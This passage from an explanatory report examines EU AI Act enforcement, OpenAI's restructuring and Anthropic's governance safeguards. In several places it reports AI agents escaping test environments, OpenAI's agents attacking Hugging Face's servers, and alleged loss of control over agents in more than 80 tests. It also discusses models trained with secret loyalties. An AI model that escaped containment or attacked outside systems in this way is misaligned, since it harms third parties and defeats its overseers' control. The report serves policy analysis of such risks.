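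In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, Euractiv reported. It asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Office asked developers whether their models run in environments they cannot escape.

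On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson had replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would start a process that can end in a fine, but it would not establish that either company had broken the law, and the Commission could still close the case.

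The Commission has moved gradually from accepting voluntary documents to issuing compulsory requests. This is slow for a technology that changes every few months, but companies that mislead the regulator now risk a fine, which they did not when they were volunteering information. None of these reports describes a demand for access to a model, although the Commission could make one without opening proceedings.

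### Whether the Act covers models before release

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers disagree, because the Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Both agents escaped during tests, so a defence lawyer would begin with Article 2(8).

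People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. A duty to assess the risks of development would achieve little if it began only after development ended. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and continuing through later versions. So a company that sells one version in Europe while testing another from the same run can hardly argue that the model is not yet on the market.

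A weaker possible reply is that an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is being tested in real-world conditions, which the Article 2(8) exemption does not cover, according to the copy of the Act published by the German consultancy DATUREX. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not meet that definition.

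Whether the Act covers internal deployment is a harder question, because the company is using the model for its own work instead of testing it. Pistillo, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent seems to meet that definition.

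The opposing argument relies on the Act's distinction between a system, which is a finished tool such as a coding agent, and a model, which is the trained network inside it. The duties on systemic risk attach to models, and the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost any useful internal model works inside such a system, since a model alone cannot edit code or start a training run.

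This answer is clever, but the same recital creates a serious difficulty for it, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The recital exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial product would probably fail the first condition and lose the exemption, but one that advises the chief executive on how to outmanoeuvre the board might well meet both conditions.

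The exemption for scientific research is less of a problem. Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which gives lighter treatment to scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By this analogy, a model trained to study deception in a laboratory would be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next product would not. The analogy isn't decisive, because scientific research is a broader category in the EU's data protection law, where it includes privately funded work and technological development.

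On these arguments, the Act's reach probably looks like this:

| Situation | Does the Act probably apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in testing, with no version on sale or in use | No | Exemption for testing before release |
| A new version of a model already on sale in Europe | Yes | The duties cover the model's whole life |
| An unreleased model that European staff use to build a product | Yes, but a court might disagree | The company has put it into service for its own use |
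| A small model built only to study deception | No | Exemption for scientific research |
| An unreleased model, unrelated to any on sale, used only in California | No, unless its output is used in Europe | No connection with the EU |

The Act can therefore reach some of the power a company holds before it sells a particular model, provided the company already does business in Europe. It can do very little about a company that operates entirely outside Europe. Most leading developers sell in Europe, so this gap is smaller in practice, but a company planning to abuse an internal model could choose one with no European connection.

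California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by expressly requiring large developers to address risks from internal use. The EU's legislators could do the same by applying the duties to any general-purpose model that a company puts into service, including for its own use. Until then, the Commission can only argue for a broad reading of the Act, and the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

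### A public inspector and a private one

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If they divided their time equally among ten developers, four people would have to read each developer's safety reports, question its engineers and test its models. Anthropic and Accenture, by contrast, expect to put billions of dollars into embedded evaluators.

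The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, with experience in areas such as frontier AI and technical auditing, would help the Office. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting in October on models escaping control. Most of the panel's members are academics, however, and none works full time as an inspector. The Commission can also hire experts for a particular evaluation, so it does not have to match AI companies' salaries permanently.

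Suitable experts may be hard to find. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. This is a sensible precaution after Enron, but the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers. The Commission would therefore have to either exclude many of the best candidates or accept the conflict of interest that a public inspector is supposed to avoid.

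The Commission is more independent than the licensed verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act, because the developer neither chooses nor pays it. It can also punish a company as well as report on it. It is harder for an American president to control, which matters if the danger is an alliance between the White House and a developer.

A licensed verifier would have more chances than the Commission to notice a problem. It would assess the largest developers continuously, while the Commission evaluates a model only when it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk. A secret loyalty gives little cause for suspicion until it is too late. The verifier could also interview employees. The Commission can demand documents and inspect a model down to its weights, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models give it no express power to question staff or search offices.

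That gap is important because inspectors could learn a lot from a developer's staff. It would also be easy to close, since the Commission can already conduct interviews and inspect premises under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. If legislators added those powers to the AI Act and funded more inspectors, the AI Office could use private evaluators for routine checks and keep its own staff for the cases a company has most reason to hide.

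## OpenAI's restructuring and the enforcement of a stated purpose

The EU's AI Act imposes the same duties on a developer regardless of its stated aims. A purpose requirement relies instead on the company's own directors, and OpenAI is the best test of this approach so far. It began as a charity, and two state attorneys general later had to decide how much of its charitable duty should still apply to a company designed to attract investors.

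### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that can match people at most work, "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Frazier (2025) quotes in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

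On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Altman was back within five days and that only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. The threat of mass resignation can restrain a chief executive, but here it protected him. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right had little effect once the staff could take their skills elsewhere.

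In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. The Markup (2025) reported that the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI in December about assets "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to step in.

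On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it did not concede any wrongdoing. Ten days later, in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's commitment to its founding principles.

The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC, which no longer caps investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the new corporation, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

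### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. Jennings listed hers in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two sets largely match, and these are the most important:

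- **Appointments.** The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
- **Power to stop a release.** A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
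- **Separate directors.** Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- **Notice.** The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, any loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must meet Bonta's office every quarter. The foundation pays for any outside experts Bonta needs to review a transaction that requires notice. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

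Even opponents of the restructuring saw value in these terms. A coalition that had urged the attorneys general to intervene called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition, counted the rule on safety decisions and the committee's powers as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

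The conditions are weaker where they depend on the foundation opposing the company. The foundation's board can give up its special shares. Bonta would get 21 days' notice, but he has no veto, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The agreement also sets no fines.

The two boards still have mostly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company board they supervise. The second of the two who do not, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

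How far the conditions limit the concentration of power depends largely on the phrase "safety and security", which they do not define. A secret loyalty in a model is clearly a security problem. The phrase less clearly covers a contract that openly gives one politician exclusive use of a powerful model. OpenAI also promised in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Jennings's conditions commit the company to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Bonta's agreement describes the Charter in similar terms but expressly requires the company only to publish it. An attorney general who wanted to challenge a power grab at OpenAI could therefore cite a relevant promise, which none of the state AI safety laws provides.

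### Who can enforce a purpose

Different bodies of law govern the foundation and the company. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the law relies mainly on the attorney general to do so. In Delaware, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's charity statute gives Bonta primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits registered elsewhere.

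Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, the charity's directors and officers can also sue, as can anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets and any private person whom the Attorney General authorises. A court can order the charity to return to its purpose or order those responsible to repay money. In serious cases, it can remove directors.

Section 362 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name a public benefit in its charter. Under section 365, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. Informed directors with no personal stake in a decision satisfy this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Section 365 also states that directors owe no duty to the public on account of the named benefit.

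Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over this balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion, which only a few of the largest investors could reach. If OpenAI goes public, as it plans to, a small fund could meet the requirement.

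Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical developer with revenue of about $10 billion a year, has the same structure as OpenAI before any agreement with the attorneys general. It is a Delaware PBC whose directors are appointed by a charitable foundation in California, and both have the mission of making AI benefit everyone. A foreign ruling party offers Cedar $10 billion for five years' exclusive use of its best model for political strategy. Cedar's directors, who have no personal stake in the deal, take legal advice and approve it, and the foundation does nothing.

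| Who might sue | Legal basis | Possible remedy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Charity law, because the foundation failed to use its control | Order to the foundation to act; removal of its directors | Fair |
| Dissenting director of the foundation | Charity law | Much the same | Fair, but few directors would sue their colleagues |
| Past donor with no remaining interest in the assets | None, unless the Attorney General authorises the suit | None | Very low |
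| Shareholder above the threshold | PBC law, because the directors struck the wrong balance | Order blocking the contract | Low |
| Shareholder below the threshold | None on the balancing duty | None | None |
| Opposition politician whom the party targets | None in either body of law | None | None |

The large shareholder would probably lose because the directors could say that $10 billion would pay for research that benefits everyone, and a judge would have trouble calling that absurd. The shareholder would also have little reason to sue, since the contract makes the shares more valuable. Damages are unlikely too, because Section 365 lets companies shield directors who have no conflict of interest from personal liability for striking the wrong balance.

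The Attorney General has a better case because a charity's directors may not compromise its purpose for investors' returns. But the foundation could make the same argument about research, which is hard to refute when the mission is as broad as benefiting everyone. OpenAI's conditions would strengthen the case considerably if the contract counted as a matter of safety and security, because Cedar's directors could not then have considered the revenue as a return to shareholders. Cedar would reply that political strategy is an ordinary line of business, and the outcome might depend on a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter.

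### Musk's suit and what the court left undecided

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $45 million in its early years and now owns a rival developer. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the nonprofit mission and profited from doing so. Because he no longer held any position at OpenAI, his case depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a particular purpose.

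In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk's request for an early order to stop OpenAI's conversion (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as quoted in *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct*. But she added that if the gifts had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" towards Musk. Fortune (2025) took this as a strong sign that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan in that case.

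In January 2026, the judge let Musk's claim against OpenAI go to trial in a ruling available on FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She wrote that the evidence was unclear, but that Musk claimed to have attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her as calling these purposes consistent with OpenAI's charter.

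The three-week trial ended in May without deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff has three years to sue for such a breach, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when Musk's direct donations stopped, and 2019, when it set up the for-profit company. Musk said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when an investment in 2023 removed the profit caps, the Daily Journal reported. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it as the court's own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said substantial evidence supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

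So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. The judge's early remarks suggest a court might well enforce a clear charitable commitment, even against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a donor has to prove that the commitment existed, show an interest in the assets and sue quickly. An attorney general needs no such interest and, in California, generally has ten years to sue.

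The trial produced evidence that others can use. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta in 2026 to revisit his agreement in light of that evidence and to commission an independent valuation of what the nonprofit is owed. *OpenAI Report Card* uses the trial documents to report a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The holdings do not show who approved the contract or whether its terms were fair. Still, the lenient standard in section 365 applies only to directors without a conflict of interest, so shareholders have a better chance of successfully challenging a deal like this than one that only violates the mission.

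### What the attorneys general did next

The first serious test of these conditions came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The safety committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it included the experiment that the agents escaped.

Delaware's Department of Justice has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Bonta sued both the foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times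 during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. In August, OpenAI had said that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

If OpenAI's directors weighed growth against safety, they broke the rule on safety decisions. Yet Bonta brought his case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title does not cite charity law. His reasons were probably practical. A prosecutor can prove that a public statement was misleading by comparing it with the facts, but proving that directors considered the wrong interests requires evidence of their private reasoning.

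The choice also affects the remedy. Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. California courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, so the total could be far higher. Unlike these remedies, a suit under charity law could change who sits on the foundation's board.

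### Whether PBC status is only a label

Most PBCs have no charity above them and no agreement with an attorney general, so only the Delaware statute holds them to their stated purpose. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), Marquis, a professor of management at Cambridge, calls the PBC structure a successful form of "ethics-washing" for AI companies. He notes that their missions are vague enough to justify almost anything. Delaware requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, although most of the harm from AI would fall on others. He thinks the label can even do damage if it persuades regulators that a company needs less oversight.

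Defenders of PBCs reply that the status protects directors who choose caution. Craigslist was an ordinary corporation, and in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against its founders, who had tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors who choose a for-profit form must accept its duties, including promoting the company's value for its shareholders. A PBC's directors could openly give the public benefit as their reason for such a decision. They could also refuse the highest bid for the company if the bidder seemed dangerous, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation who decide to sell control usually have to seek the best price.

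This protection is modest, because courts already rarely second-guess the directors of an ordinary corporation who delay a product. Those directors can nearly always argue that caution serves the company in the long run. PBC law permits directors to restrain a company but hardly ever compels them to. It also does not stop shareholders from replacing directors, and since 2020 a majority of the voting shares has generally been enough to drop PBC status. Cautious directors therefore need someone who will keep them in office, such as the foundation at OpenAI or the trustees who elect directors at some other companies.

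### What a binding purpose would need

To enforce a company's stated purpose, a legislature would first need to make that purpose more specific. Marquis wants measurable goals with deadlines, written into a company's governing documents and tied to managers' bonuses. That works for carbon emissions but less well for abuse of power, which has no obvious yearly target and would be better addressed by a short list of prohibitions. For example, a charter could forbid the company to train a secret loyalty into any model, to give one political group exclusive use of its strongest system, or to let any executive work alone with a model that has no safeguards. The general mission could remain as a guide for unforeseen cases.

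A specifically worded purpose would also limit the official who enforces it. An official who can sue over anything that fails to benefit humanity has a pretext to harass almost any developer, which matters if the danger of concentrated power comes from government.

Someone outside the company must be able to enforce its stated purpose. Attorneys general have the legal powers, but Frazier doubts that they have the resources to hold such large companies to account, and would prefer a federal charter. They also have other interests, and a state that wants a company to stay may be slow to sue it. The first condition in Bonta's agreement with OpenAI concerns keeping the company's headquarters in California, and the preamble emphasises jobs and tax revenue. California can already authorise private people to sue on the public's behalf, which partly addresses the problem. A statute could give employees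 or a licensed auditor a similar right, limited to the specific prohibitions and with a judge screening out weak cases early.

Lawmakers could also strengthen the check inside the company. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law would need to specify the committee's staff, access to information and independence.

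The remedy has to come before the damage becomes irreversible. Musk's case took almost two years to reach a verdict on whether he had sued in time. A better rule would make certain transactions void unless a court approved them first, so that delay would hurt the company instead of the public. Courts would also need the power to suspend a director or executive quickly and to appoint someone to secure the models in the meantime. Even then, a court order works only if the staff obey it. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board, which had legal authority over the company. AI systems that obeyed only a chief executive would support that executive even more reliably.

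## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the limits of internal safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. OpenAI has a foundation to appoint its directors, while Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's second safeguard is its safety policy, which until February 2026 committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its precautions fell behind. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings for the sale show how much power the trust has and who can take that power away.

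### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect, dismiss and sue the directors, who therefore tend to put shareholders' finances first. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with the company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out, even though AI could do the public enormous harm or good. Anthropic hoped that a trust with power over most board seats would give directors a reason to consider the public too.

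That power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and never expires. The trust uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The trust could at first elect only one of five directors, and its power grew in stages. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four to February 2026.

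The trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. By the time of the offering, one place was empty and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original group. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the other three trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

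Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They do receive advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and they can ask for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by three of the lawyers who designed the trust.

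The trust's right to elect most of the board does not guarantee its appointees a majority if it leaves a seat empty. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and a director elected by investors. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months he needed only the other two directors' support to win a vote against the trust's appointees.

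### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Most shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | Most shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
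| T | The trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single share lets them control the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute this control, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders had never had extra votes before, and the share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for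 Mega-IPO*.

The trust could be amended from the start, and in 2023 Morley and his colleagues described three ways to change it substantially. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained its board majority, they could instead agree one with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe", and the majority it required would grow over time.

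Critics thought the failsafe might make the trust useless. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check this because the company kept the trust agreement secret for three years. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust as opaque. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later, when it applied to sell shares to the public. American securities law requires extensive disclosure from companies that do this, and the filing revealed more about the trust than years of requests had.

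The filing partly addresses the critics' concerns. Outside investors hold less than half of the general vote, so they probably could not overturn the trust by themselves. But the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Employees may not be a reliable check on the founders, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023. If Anthropic's staff did the same in a dispute between the founders and the trust, the trust could lose its powers.

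### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and required stronger safeguards at each one. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Many people regarded this as the most serious promise any developer had made, because it did not depend on what rivals did.

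In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest safeguards to the second group. In place of the old commitment, the company promised to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The developer that stopped would also fall behind in research that needs the strongest models. Anthropic had found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made threshold-based rules hard to apply. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped in 2023, when it expected its policy to become a model for laws that would bind everyone.

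Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment, and the plan based on it, are adequate. But the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable, so Anthropic's adds relatively little, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. This gives the trustees something close to a veto over the reasoning that ended the pause commitment. The check would be stronger if someone other than management decided when this exception applied, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals.

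Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

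The prospectus gives some support to the charge of inconsistency. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The statement identifies the central weakness of the original promise, which would have mattered only when keeping it became expensive, and which the company withdrew before then. The statement does not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its competitors'.

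### What insiders can do that a regulator cannot

Anthropic's safeguards still have some advantages over outside regulation. The company's Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous capabilities, checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the result, the company may delay the release or restrict access. A state regulator would usually learn of the risk from a report published with the model or a quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

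Internal rules can also cover models that a statute misses. The red team tests even the Claude models that fell below the computing threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. A company can also change its tests as soon as its engineers find better ones, without waiting for a legislature to act.

The trust could act quickly in an emergency if the trustees knew about it. If they discovered that Anthropic's chief executive had ordered engineers to train a secret loyalty into a model, they could replace any directors they had appointed who refused to act, and the new majority could dismiss him without first asking a court. But the trustees rely on the company for information, and the chief executive would be the person best placed to hide the order from them.

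Whether the trustees have the right expertise is debatable. Anthropic wants them to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees in November had made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, had done so, but he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. This may matter less for the problem of concentrated power, because Bernanke has run an independent central bank and knows a good deal about resisting pressure from powerful people.

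Frequent turnover may be a greater handicap. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust, but he had left by October. Two of the four trustees at the time of the offering had served for less than six months, which is little time to learn how a developer trains its models or which employees will speak frankly.

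### Dependence on founders and investors

The February decision is the clearest example of a safeguard failing because it was amended. The policy then in force allowed the board to change it after consulting the trust, so the trustees had no veto. Their appointees were also not yet a majority of the board, because the fourth, Vas Narasimhan, did not join until April. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a board controlled by the trust would do. Such a board has since had chances to restore the commitment, but has not done so.

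Investors have little influence through votes but more through contracts. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, excluding some extra shares sold by the underwriters, and both hold non-voting stock. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic's equipment, offers it loans to pay for that equipment and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

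The larger pressure comes from Anthropic's own spending commitments. It has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing, and $70.7 billion of it is due in the year from 30 September 2026. Sharma suggests that boards test a safety commitment by asking what a 90-day delay would cost. If the payments are spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $17 billion in that time, even if it delayed a release. It could afford this, because the offering and a concurrent private share sale left it with about $117 billion. A longer pause would be much harder to explain to shareholders who had just bought shares expecting rapid growth.

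The founders' control lets them turn down business without fear of dismissal by investors, as they did when they refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. It also protects them from dismissal if they abuse their power. The trust is the only body designed to stop them, and they can weaken it if employees agree.

No public official is responsible for enforcing the trust. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, set up to pursue an aim instead of supporting particular people. Because it is not a charity, the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation do not supervise it. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce its terms, and so can outside shareholders who hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the closing price on 20 November, a stake that large would have cost roughly $100 billion. By contrast, shareholders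 need only $2 million of stock to sue a listed public benefit corporation over its balancing duty.

Anthropic also judges its own success. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress towards five broad aims and ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. But experts told the Associated Press that it has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The trustees can criticise the assessment, but no outsider can require a different one.

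### Gradual drift or reasonable change

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that structures like these are unlikely to hold a company to its social aims for long. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how markets push companies towards profit even when their owners prefer otherwise. For example, a bidder might try to buy a clean factory and run it more cheaply by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because one person's refusal would not stop the takeover. The article applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer depends on a few investors, suppliers and employees who are hard to replace and can pull it towards profit whatever its charter requires.

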